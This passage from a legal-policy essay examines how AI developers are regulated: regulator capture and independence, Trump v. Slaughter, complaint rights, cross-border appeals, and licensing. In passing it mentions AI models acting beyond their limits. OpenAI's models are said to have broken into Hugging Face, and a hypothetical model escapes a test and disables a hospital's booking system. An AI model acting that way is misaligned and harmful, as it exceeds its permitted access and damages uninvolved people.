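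Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule costs developers €40 million a year and prevents €100 million of damage. If lobbying weakens the rule until it prevents only €60 million at the same cost, the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If the rule prevents only €30 million, the capture is strong, and the public would do better to scrap or replace the rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and they object when people treat it as a reason to abolish a regulator.

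### Why independence doesn't settle the matter

Carpenter and Moss wrote mainly about industry, but politicians can divert a regulator too. Political influence is harder to classify, because voters elect politicians partly to change what regulators do. If a government campaigns on lighter treatment for open-source models and then tells its regulator to give them low priority, a regulator that obeys isn't captured. But a regulator is captured if it drops its case against Corvane, the imaginary developer, after a call from a minister who wants the case dropped because Corvane is building a data centre in the minister's constituency. The open-source policy applies to every firm in the same position and parliament can debate it, while nobody outside the call knows about the favour to Corvane.

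A government can influence a regulator it supervises without giving it instructions. In Germany, state governments oversaw the authorities that enforced data-protection law against private firms. Germany defended this as democratic control, arguing that officials with power over citizens should answer to a minister, who answers to parliament. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the European Court of Justice held that the arrangement broke EU law. It reasoned that a state government might want access to a company's databases or might favour companies that matter to the regional economy. The risk of such influence was enough without proof that it had happened, partly because officials might adjust their decisions in advance to please their supervisors.

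The ruling means that industry can gain influence over an authority through the minister who controls it. The Court answered concerns about democracy by saying that parliament or the government may still appoint an authority's managers, and that legislators define its powers and require it to report. Politicians have no say over individual cases, but courts can review the authority's decisions.

Independent officials, whom no minister can overrule, may drift towards the views of the firms they deal with every week, and voters can do little about it. Someone also has to choose these officials. In 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, to the three-member commission that supervises many of the largest American technology firms under the GDPR. Campaigners objected, but by Carpenter and Moss's test an earlier job proves nothing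 about later decisions, and someone who knows how Meta works could be a tougher regulator than an outsider. Still, Ireland's legal guarantee of independence did not prevent the appointment, and it now protects Sweeney from dismissal as it would any other commissioner.

### How the EU protects its regulators

Article 52 of the GDPR requires data-protection authorities to act with "complete independence". Their members may not seek or take instructions, and governments must give the authorities enough staff and money. Under Article 53, members can be dismissed early only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken an earlier version of the independence requirement by abolishing the office of its data-protection commissioner, András Jóri, more than two years before his term ended and giving the work to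 a new authority under someone else.

National AI authorities have weaker protection. Article 70 of the AI Act requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it doesn't expressly forbid instructions from ministers or limit dismissals. Italy gave the work to its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency, which both answer to the prime minister's office. The Act is stricter where the government may be the offender. Under Article 74, the authorities that check high-risk AI used by police and border forces must be data-protection authorities or meet the same conditions.

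The AI Office has no separate independence because it is part of the Commission. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but commissioners also conduct the EU's trade policy. According to press reports, the Commission delayed a competition fine on Google for several days in September 2025 after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected while the EU was waiting for the United States to cut its tariffs on European cars. The Commission then fined Google €2.95 billion.

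A few days' delay did little harm, but the next objection could delay a case against an AI developer for longer. Article 101 of the AI Act bases fines on factors such as the gravity and duration of the breach, not on tariffs. A developer could allege a misuse of powers in court if a trade dispute pushed its fine up, but it would have no reason to sue if the Commission quietly dropped the case to protect car exporters.

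### Trump v. Slaughter

For about 90 years, commissioners of the US Federal Trade Commission had protection from dismissal similar to that of European data-protection officials. Congress let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in Humphrey's Executor (1935). In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of those faults. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

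Slaughter sued and won in a lower court, but lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts's argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has three steps:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president.
2. The FTC uses that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on the government's behalf.
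3. The president must therefore be able to remove the people who run it at will, because otherwise they would not answer to the president, and through the president to the voters.

The Court overruled Humphrey's Executor. Roberts also disputed that protecting officials from removal by the president takes politics out of an agency, writing that it often makes them more subservient to Congress. This is a serious point, since Congress sets the FTC's budget and can summon its commissioners to hearings. But members of Congress disagree with one another, and none of them can fire a commissioner just before a vote.

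*A President Unbound*, a critical article in the *California Law Review*, notes that in 1988 the Court repeated the older view that removing commissioners at will would threaten a commission's independence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

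On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*) describes it more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let Cook argue her case.

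The president can now fire FTC commissioners for pressing their investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI or for closing it. Voters are unlikely to punish a president who interferes, because few people choose a president over one FTC case. The ruling also makes it very hard for Congress to create an independent AI commission. It changes little for the three bills that would put an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, because the president could already fire the commerce secretary.

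The Congressional Research Service describes several options Congress still has. Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before an agency acts, or a supermajority vote that would need support from the minority party's members. These rules would make it harder for a president's appointees to punish a critic but easier for them to protect a friend, because the rules can stop an agency from acting but can't force it to act.

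State attorneys general do not answer to the president or the rest of the federal government. Voters elect them in 43 states, so campaign donors can influence them.

| Authority | Who can direct it in a single case | Who can remove its leaders early |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection authorities | Nobody | The body named in national law, only for serious misconduct or loss of qualification |
| National AI authorities in the EU | The AI Act doesn't say | The AI Act doesn't say |
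| AI Office | The Commission | The Commission, under EU staff rules |
| US Federal Trade Commission | In practice, the president | The president, for any reason |

### Checking the evaluators

Industry can also influence a regulator through its outside experts. Before appointing someone to evaluate a model, the European Commission must consider whether the expert has recent contracts with an AI provider or shares owners, managers, staff or resources with one. Work for a rival of the model's developer also counts, since an expert paid by one developer may have a reason to be hard on another. The Commission must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for it before, but the regulation doesn't specify whether that should count for or against the expert.

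None of these ties automatically disqualifies anyone. A strict ban on such ties could rule out evaluators such as Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024.

The larger gap is that Article 3 of the regulation doesn't stop an evaluator from joining the developer a week after the appointment ends. Experts must stay independent throughout the appointment and keep secrets afterwards, but one who hopes for a job offer has a reason to be lenient. The rules are stricter for the accused firm's outside lawyers, who must report taking a job with the firm, and for EU officials, who must tell the Commission about new jobs for two years after leaving. The Commission could write a similar reporting duty into each evaluator's contract.

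### When an American regulator does nothing

In the early 1980s, Larry Chaney and other prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The justices reasoned that an agency has to choose where to spend limited staff and doesn't coerce anyone by declining to act. They compared the choice to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

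Congress can rebut the presumption by telling an agency when it must enforce. The Court also left room to challenge a policy so extreme that it amounts to an agency abandoning its duties. Neither exception helps much when an agency drops a case against one firm. The insurers in the airbag case could sue because the government had changed a rule, but an agency that ignores a breach leaves the rule as it was.

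If the FTC closed its inquiry, Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into, almost certainly couldn't make the agency reopen it. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI, because US computer-crime law lets some victims claim damages. That law covers only intentional access, so judges would have to decide whose intention counts when a model acts by itself.

Legislators can write a better remedy. American campaign-finance law lets people go to court to challenge the Federal Election Commission's dismissal of their complaints. If the court finds the dismissal unlawful and the commission ignores the ruling, the complainant can sue the alleged offender directly.

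### What a data-protection complaint can achieve

Under the GDPR, people who think a firm has misused their data can complain to an authority, which must investigate as far as appropriate and tell them the outcome.

In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that national judges must be able to review in full a data-protection authority's decision on a complaint. Two Germans had complained that SCHUFA, a credit agency, was still keeping records of debts from which a court had released them, long after the public insolvency register had deleted the information. The data-protection authority in Hesse declined to act. It argued that a complaint was like a petition, so judges could check only whether the authority had dealt with the matter, but the Court disagreed.

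Land Hessen (2024) concerned the same authority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024), a savings bank employee had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank acted against her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on. The customer found out by chance, complained, and asked a court to make the authority act against the bank, which he thought should be fined.

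An authority may choose not to use its corrective powers if the firm has already taken the necessary measures on its own initiative, according to the European Court of Justice's *Personal data protection* (2024). Nanayakkara (2024) adds that an authority need not act where doing so would not be appropriate, necessary or proportionate.

A complainant can therefore have a judge check the whole decision but can't demand a punishment. This seems about right. If complainants could demand fines, angry customers could set the regulator's priorities. Because the regulator must investigate and explain its decision, and a judge checks the explanation, it can't easily drop a case as a favour.

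### Who can complain about a model

The AI Act gives people much less. Under Article 85 anyone can report a breach, but only to a market surveillance authority, which must take the report into account but isn't required by the article to answer it. National authorities have no power over general-purpose models, though a complaint about ChatGPT might still reach the AI Office because OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model it runs on.

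Under Article 89, only downstream providers, the businesses that build AI systems on top of models, have a right to complain about a model itself. Their complaint must set out the facts and explain which rule they believe the developer broke.

Suppose Corvane's model escapes from a test and disables a hospital's booking system. A company that sells a chatbot built on the model complains, and the Commission opens proceedings. Corvane then promises better containment, and the Commission decides to close the case. It must first hear the chatbot company, but it doesn't have to hear the hospital, because being attacked by a model doesn't make the hospital a downstream provider. If the Commission had never opened proceedings, Article 6 of the regulation would not have required it to hear either of them.

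The chatbot company would have a fair chance of challenging the closure in court. EU judges have long let complainants in competition cases contest the rejection of their complaints, although no court has yet applied this to the AI Act. In those cases the judges check that the Commission studied the complaint carefully and gave reasons, but they let it set its own priorities. The hospital's challenge would probably fail at the start, because the hospital would have to show that the closure concerned it directly and individually.

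Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows lawsuits over a failure to act. The complainant must first call on the Commission to act, wait two months for a response and then sue within two more. This would not help the hospital either. Private parties can sue only over a decision that the Commission should have addressed to them or that would concern them directly and individually, and a fine is addressed to the developer. The Commission can also defeat the claim by answering, even with a refusal, because any answer ends the failure to act. In 1989 the Court of Justice rejected an attempt by Star Fruit, a Belgian banana trader, to make the Commission bring a case against France, because the Commission was free to decide whether to bring one.

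National governments and the European Parliament can sue without showing that a decision concerns them. In 2021 Parliament sued the Commission for not using its power to withhold EU money from governments that undermine the rule of law, and dropped the case in 2022 after the Commission moved against Hungary. A similar lawsuit over an AI case would be difficult, because under Article 101 the Commission "may" impose fines but doesn't have to.

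| Who | Right to complain about a model under Article 89 | Right to comment before closure | Chance of challenging the closure in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business that builds on the model | Yes | Yes, if its complaint led to the proceedings | Fair, but untested |
| Organisation that the model attacked | No | No | Poor |
| Individual user | No | No | Poor |
| Government or European Parliament | No | No | Can sue, but the Commission has wide discretion |

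The hospital could write to the AI Office informally, or complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise the Commission but can't overrule it. Consumer organisations can bring collective lawsuits against developers that break the AI Act, but a hospital isn't a consumer. It would have to sue Corvane for damages in a national court, probably without the evidence the Commission had gathered.

The hospital might not even learn why the case ended, because Article 6 doesn't require the Commission to publish its reasons for closing one. A short public explanation, with business secrets removed, would take the AI Office little time. The hospital still couldn't challenge the closure, but members of the European Parliament could judge whether the Commission had dropped the case for a good reason.

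## Appeals when several authorities share a decision

When several authorities have shaped a decision to punish a developer, the developer has to work out which one to sue, and where. The hospital that Corvane's model attacked would instead struggle to find any court that would hear its case.

Suppose Ireland's data-protection authority investigates Corvane and plans to fine it €40 million. A board of European regulators then orders the Irish authority to treat the breach as more serious, and the fine becomes €150 million. If Corvane sues only in Dublin, the Irish judges can't strike down the board's order, because only the EU courts in Luxembourg may declare an act of an EU body invalid. If it sues only in Luxembourg, the Irish fine stands while the EU courts consider the order.

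EU judges usually look at which authority had the real power to decide. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that only the EU courts could review a refusal to let Fininvest, Silvio Berlusconi's holding company, keep a large stake in an Italian bank. The Bank of Italy had prepared the refusal, but the European Central Bank had made the decision. This rule is harder to apply in data protection, because the European body decides in the middle of the case and a national authority issues the final decision.

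### How the GDPR divides the work

When a firm handles personal data in several EU countries, the authority where it has its main European establishment leads the case, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects their objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, made up of the heads of the national authorities, under Article 65 of the GDPR. The Board's decision binds all the authorities concerned, and the lead authority must follow it in the final decision.

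Article 78 lets the firm challenge that final decision in the courts of the country whose authority issued it. Under Article 83(8), any power to fine must come with "effective judicial remedy and due process". Neither article sets out how the firm can challenge the part that the Board decided.

In December 2018, the Irish authority began investigating whether WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later it circulated a draft decision with a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, and in 2021 the European Data Protection Board found further infringements and told the Irish authority to reconsider the amount. The Irish authority then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

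WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision. In December 2022 the judges refused to hear the case because they regarded that decision as an intermediate step and thought WhatsApp should challenge the Irish decision in an Irish court. This approach has the advantage of giving the firm one decision to challenge in one court, but the Irish judges would have been reviewing a decision whose main findings the Irish authority had no power to change.

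The Court of Justice reversed that ruling on 10 February 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR* (2026), the Board had taken a final position on every issue put to it and the national authorities could not alter the result, so WhatsApp could sue the Board directly. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, had recommended this outcome. In the extract of the opinion published by IEU Monitoring (2025), the Advocate General described the case as an example of a general problem with shared procedures, which is deciding which acts a firm can challenge and which courts should hear each challenge.

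The Court sent the question of whether WhatsApp broke the law back to the General Court more than seven years after the investigation began.

A right to sue the Board also creates a risk for firms that don't use it. According to the GDPR's preamble, a firm that could have sued the Board directly but missed the two-month deadline can't later ask a national judge to refer the validity of the Board's decision to the EU Court of Justice. A careful firm will now file two lawsuits, one against the Board's decision and one against the fine. In Ireland the deadline for appealing against the fine is only 28 days, so the firm may have to appeal there before its lawyers have fully reviewed the Board's decision.

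Each court can also review only part of the dispute. The General Court can annul the Board's decision, but the GDPR doesn't give it unlimited jurisdiction over fines. An Irish court can change the amount, but it has to accept the Board's findings unless they are annulled. A firm that thinks the Board overstated how serious its conduct was may need to win in the General Court before an Irish judge can do much to reduce the €225 million fine.

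### A hearing before the Board decides

EU legislators have tried to improve the firm's position earlier in the case with Regulation 2025/2518, which sets common procedures for cross-border GDPR cases. The regulation was published on 12 December 2025 (European Parliament, *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*) and applies from 2 April 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *Cross Border Processing Complaints*. So far, each country's own law has decided most of what an accused firm could see and when it could reply.

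Under the new rights set out in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), the lead authority must give the firm its preliminary findings and access to the file at the same time. The final decision may not allege infringements that the findings left out, or rely on facts the firm had no chance to discuss. The Commission's procedure for AI fines has no written rule of this kind.

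The firm also gets a hearing when other authorities intervene. Before the Board adopts a binding decision, the firm can respond to new elements, including objections based on a different reading of the law from the one in the lead authority's draft. In the invented Irish case, while the fine was still €40 million, Corvane could explain why its breach was less serious than the objectors thought.

Limiting the final decision to the preliminary findings can also help a guilty firm. If the lead authority is too friendly with a local company, it can write narrow findings, and the Board can't widen them at the end. The regulation therefore brings the other authorities in sooner. The lead authority must send them a summary of the key issues within three months of confirming that the case is its own, and they have four weeks to comment. If they still disagree about the scope of a case that began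 with a complaint, the Board can settle the dispute urgently. This procedure doesn't cover cases the lead authority opened on its own initiative, where it keeps more control over what it investigates.

Some of the new rights are weaker than they look. Missing one of the regulation's deadlines does not by itself invalidate an authority's decision. The authority can also answer the firm's arguments for the first time in the final decision, without letting the firm reply again. The rules on hearings apply only to investigations opened, or complaints lodged, after the start date, so they don't cover any data-protection case now open against an AI developer.

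### OpenAI's appeal in Rome

OpenAI won its appeal against Italy's €15 million fine because the authority entitled to decide the case changed while it was open. The Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, decided on the fine on 2 November 2024, and Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) reported it when it became public that December. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the ordinary court in Rome, shows that the Garante kept three of the complaints behind its 2023 emergency order against ChatGPT, about training data, privacy notices and age checks. The Garante added complaints that OpenAI had not reported a data breach of 20 March 2023 and had never run an information campaign that the Garante ordered that April.

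Besides the fine, the Garante ordered a six-month public information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

OpenAI had no establishment in Europe when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national authority could act in its own territory. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. Italy's Garante opened sanction proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment and became the lead authority. The Garante continued its case, held a hearing in April and issued the fine in November.

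OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal and asked the court at least to reduce the fine. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland.

The GDPR has no rule for a firm that acquires a European establishment in the middle of a case. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante argued that only continuing breaches move. It had sent Ireland the parts of the case it considered continuing, and kept the breaches it thought were complete before February 2024.

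The judge rejected this for two main reasons. First, no legal text made the distinction, and the Board said in its opinion only that the question arose "mainly" with continuing breaches. Second, the distinction would force a court to decide what kind of breach the firm had committed before it could decide which authority could investigate, and it could leave two authorities investigating the same facts. The judge added that other national authorities had passed their OpenAI cases to Ireland.

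The second reason is stronger because the Board's opinion is guidance and doesn't bind a court. The Garante's approach still makes some sense, because the people affected were in Italy, Italian officials had already gathered the evidence, and no other authority had a better claim to the case when the alleged breaches began.

The result also gives firms an incentive to open an office in a country with a slower or friendlier regulator once an investigation begins. In its opinion, the Board tells authorities to check that such a move is genuine. OpenAI's move probably was, because it created the Irish company six days before the Garante's emergency order. The Garante could have avoided the problem by issuing a final decision before 15 February 2024, which would have kept the case in Rome.

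No court has yet tested the Garante's accusations. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the judgment, described it as overturning the substance of the decision. The judge's reasons became public only on 28 May. They show that the judge never examined the other nine grounds, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out in an article summarised in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

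*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, argues that losing on procedure amounted in practice to losing on the merits. That is about right for the Garante. The Irish authority could still investigate the same conduct, but the privacy policy and data breach at issue date from 2023. The Garante could appeal only to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, and only on points of law. By early December 2026, there was no public report that it had done so.

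### Clearview's appeal in Britain

Britain left the EU's one-stop shop in 2021, so a firm fined by the UK Information Commissioner has only one authority to sue and one court system to appeal through. Clearview AI's case has still taken longer than OpenAI's. Clearview copies photographs of faces from the public internet, turns each face into a set of numbers, and lets clients in criminal law enforcement and national security search tens of billions of images for a match.

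In May 2022 the Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 for using British residents' pictures unlawfully and served an enforcement notice. The notice may matter more to the company than the fine, because Clearview argues that having to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider the facts and replace a fine with its own. The tribunal first considered whether the Commissioner had any power over the company. Clearview had no office in Britain. British organisations had run 721 trial searches between June 2019 and March 2020, but by the time of the fine Clearview's clients were in the United States and countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico.

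| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Information Commissioner | Fined Clearview and served an enforcement notice |
| October 2023 | First-tier Tribunal | Held that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction |
| January 2025 | Upper Tribunal | Gave the Commissioner permission to appeal, which the First-tier Tribunal had refused |
| October 2025 | Upper Tribunal | Held that the Commissioner did have jurisdiction and sent the case back |
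| December 2025 | Upper Tribunal | Gave Clearview permission to appeal |
| October 2026 | Court of Appeal | Heard the appeal over three days |

The First-tier Tribunal took nearly a year to write its 2023 decision and apologised for the delay. It accepted that Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, which can bring a foreign company under British data-protection law. But it found that the law did not apply because the company's relevant customers were all foreign law-enforcement agencies, as the law firm EIP explains in *Clearview AI victorious on a fact specific exemption*.

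Three judges of the Upper Tribunal disagreed with the First-tier Tribunal about the exemption. In *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), they held that it covers only activities that EU member states kept for themselves when they gave powers to the EU. A private company doesn't gain that protection by selling to foreign police. The judges also read "monitoring" broadly, so that software that collects and sorts faces for later use can count even if no person is watching. A company can also fall under the law because someone else uses its data for monitoring.

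Clearview's best argument is about respect between states. A British regulator's order to delete pictures would affect how police in Brazil look for suspects, and Britain would probably object if a Brazilian regulator's order affected British police in the same way. Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened in the case, answers that only governments can claim immunity for acts of state, and that Clearview doesn't claim it for its own activities. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the group's account of the appeal. If the Court of Appeal finds that Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, the appeal fails whatever the judges think about its clients.

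The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment had been reported by early December. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which will consider for the first time whether the company broke the law. The Upper Tribunal has told that tribunal to keep most of the facts already found, which should save some time. By then at least four and a half years will have passed since the fine.

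Deciding jurisdiction first was reasonable in 2022 because, if Clearview was right, it would have been spared a full trial by an authority with no power over it. But the first tribunal had already heard evidence about how the database worked. It could also have ruled on the breaches, so that a higher court that disagreed about jurisdiction could have finished the case. The Rome judge could likewise have ruled on OpenAI's other nine grounds, although Italian courts normally stop once they find that an authority lacked competence.

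Clearview has no establishment in the EU, so it has no lead authority and can't use the one-stop shop. Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it separately, for a total of about €90 million, and each fine has to be appealed in the courts of the country that imposed it. OpenAI avoids this because it has an Irish subsidiary. A small developer that can't afford a European office may end up answering to more regulators than a large one.

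### Which court hears an AI Act case

Under the AI Act, the court that hears a developer's challenge depends more on the product than on where the firm is based. Developers challenge the Commission's decisions about general-purpose models in the General Court. If a national authority penalises a firm over a finished AI system, the firm challenges the penalty in the national courts, where Article 99 of the Act requires effective judicial remedies and due process.

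The July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, changed Article 75 to give the AI Office exclusive competence over an AI system whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions. Such a provider no longer has to deal with 27 national authorities over its chatbot, but it can also no longer challenge the regulator's decisions in its national courts.

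Suppose it is 2028, and Corvane has its European headquarters in Dublin. It sells a chatbot built on its own model and licenses the model to Merel, an imaginary Dutch company, which turns it into a chatbot that interviews job applicants. Investigators find that the model rates women below equally qualified men, and that both companies kept applicants' conversations without telling them. Merel's system is high-risk under the Act because it helps decide who gets a job.

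| Decision | Who takes it | Where the firm challenges it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on Corvane over the model | European Commission | General Court, which can also change the amount |
| Order to withdraw Corvane's own chatbot | European Commission, through the AI Office | General Court |
| Fine on Merel over the recruitment chatbot | Dutch authority | Dutch courts |
| GDPR fine on Corvane | Irish authority | Irish courts |
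| Binding decision in Corvane's GDPR case | European Data Protection Board | General Court, within two months |

Merel would naturally blame the model. The Dutch authority doesn't have a model supervisor's power to demand Corvane's training records, but it can ask the AI Office to obtain the information it needs. That information is evidence, and a Dutch judge can give it the weight it deserves. But if the Commission had formally decided that Corvane's model complied with the Act, Merel could win in the Netherlands only by making an argument that didn't contradict that decision, or by persuading the Dutch judge to ask the Court of Justice whether the decision was valid.

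The WhatsApp ruling could apply to a ban on Merel's chatbot. Under Article 81 of the AI Act, if another country objects to the Dutch ban, the Commission decides whether it is justified. If it is, every member state must restrict the chatbot; otherwise, the Netherlands must lift the ban. Either way the national authorities have little choice, which is what allowed WhatsApp to sue the Board. Merel could probably sue the Commission in Luxembourg while its case against the original ban continued at home, although no court has yet ruled on this. If it waited for the Dutch judgment, it might miss the two-month deadline for suing the Commission.

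A developer can also change which authority regulates it by modifying its product. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a new model if it modifies an existing one using more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. If Merel retrained Corvane's model that heavily halfway through the Dutch investigation, it would become the provider of both the model and the chatbot, and could argue that the case now belonged to the AI Office. A judge who followed the reasoning in OpenAI's appeal might then annul a Dutch fine without examining how the chatbot treated women.

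The legislators could prevent this by barring any change of competent authority once the current one has sent the firm its preliminary findings. The European Data Protection Board preferred to allow changes until the final decision, because it wanted the authority that decides a case to be the one best placed to enforce the result. That is an advantage when a firm moves its headquarters, but it matters less when a firm has only retrained a model, since the Dutch authority could still collect a fine from a Dutch company.

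## Approval in advance and informal pressure

A fine or a ban is a decision the developer can appeal. A government can also require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, or persuade it to hold the model back, which leaves no formal decision to appeal. US officials tried persuasion in 2026, and one of the three AI bills in Congress would require permission.

### Who has to convince whom

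Suppose Corvane, the imaginary developer, has finished a model, and two competent evaluators disagree about whether it gives hackers serious help. If the law only punishes breaches, Corvane can release the model, and the regulator must later prove that it broke a rule. If the law requires a licence, Corvane can't sell the model until it convinces the regulator that the model is safe enough. Whoever has the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear, so the same evidence would favour Corvane under the first law and the regulator under the second.

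Requiring approval in advance also shifts the burden of delay from the public to the developer. Suppose the model would earn Corvane $3 million a day for 180 days, until a newer one replaces it. A 60-day review would cost Corvane $180 million, a third of the model's total earnings. Under a law that only punishes breaches, the model stays on sale while officials investigate, so the public is at risk during that time if the model is dangerous. Officials also have a reason to be slow with licences, because people will blame them for approving a dangerous model but seldom notice when a safe one arrives late.

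When an agency misses its deadline to decide on an application, the law can treat the application as approved or as refused, and the United States has used both rules for drugs. From 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company gave up in 1962, doctors in other countries had found that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress then changed the law so that a company could not sell a new drug until the agency approved it.

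Proposals for AI have revived the older approach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a blueprint in which the government evaluates a model before release but can't block it, and the developer may go ahead if the evaluators miss their deadline. The think tank objects that this check is only as strong as the staffing of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It also thinks government testers might be faster and more independent than the private assessors the blueprint relies on, since there are only about five leading developers.

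American merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. To stop the deal, officials have to prove their case in court. A similar rule for AI would give officials time to test a model without making the developer prove that it is safe, although a judge would have to settle technical disputes quickly.

The case for acting in advance is strongest when punishment afterwards would achieve little. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works badly when the responsible party couldn't pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit. A start-up whose model contributed to a billion-dollar cyberattack couldn't pay, and no court can recall weights that a developer has published. But Shavell also noted that firms often know more about their risks than regulators do, which is a reason to let them decide and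 hold them liable for their mistakes.

### When a developer gains a right to a hearing

American due process protects people from losing something they already have, so it may not protect someone who is only applying for a licence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the government could require approval before a developer trains a model, publishes its weights or sells access to it. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and the paper mainly advises legislators on how to win in court.

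Mark and Scher start from Board of Regents v. Roth (1972). A Wisconsin university hired David Roth to teach for one year, then declined to renew his contract without explaining why. The Supreme Court held that he hoped for another year but had no "legitimate claim of entitlement" to one, so the university owed him no hearing. A developer applying for its first licence may also have only a hope of getting it. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find a protected interest before a model exists, although the money a developer has already spent could give it an argument.

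One proposal is for legislators to define in law what a developer can expect before, during and after it holds a licence, and to start certification while the developer is still planning a model. Under this proposal, licences would lapse unless the developer renewed them, because a permanent licence would create a permanent entitlement.

A developer is much better protected once it has a licence. Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they deposited enough money to cover a possible claim. In Bell v. Burson (1971), the Supreme Court required the state to first hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was at fault. Mark and Scher conclude that a court might also require the government to give a developer a hearing before ending its licence. In an emergency the hearing could come later, as it did for the coal mines.

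Mark and Scher call the due-process concerns negligible, but courts might recognise a developer's protected interest earlier than Mark and Scher expect, because Corvane wants to sell something it made, unlike Roth, who wanted a job that belonged to the state. In the Ralls case, owning the wind farms was enough to trigger due process, even though the company had skipped a voluntary review that could have cleared the purchase in advance.

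A developer's right to approval can also depend on the wording of the licensing law. If the agency "shall" approve any model that passes certain tests, many courts would treat a developer whose model passes as entitled to approval. If the agency "may" approve it, they probably wouldn't. Legislators who want a flexible agency will therefore tend to choose "may", which gives applicants fewer rights.

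Under the Administrative Procedure Act, if a company applies on time to renew a licence for a continuing activity, the licence generally stays valid until the agency decides on the application. Unless Congress made an exception, an agency couldn't end Corvane's licence by ignoring a timely renewal application.

### Whether a licence restrains speech

A prior restraint is an official order that stops people from speaking or publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government hadn't justified stopping them. One justice's test, which Mark and Scher adopt, would require proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

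A licensing scheme can pass a less demanding test if it has the right safeguards. Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore cinema owner, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. In 1965 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the state's procedure was too slow and put the burden on exhibitors to win permission. Mark and Scher draw four requirements from such cases: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Licensing usually requires the applicant to prove its case, but if releasing a model counts as speech, the regulator would have to prove that Corvane's model is dangerous.

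Mark and Scher think training algorithms are probably protected speech, because people write and discuss them. They think weights probably aren't, since weights are instructions to a machine. They expect courts to protect a model's answers as the user's speech.

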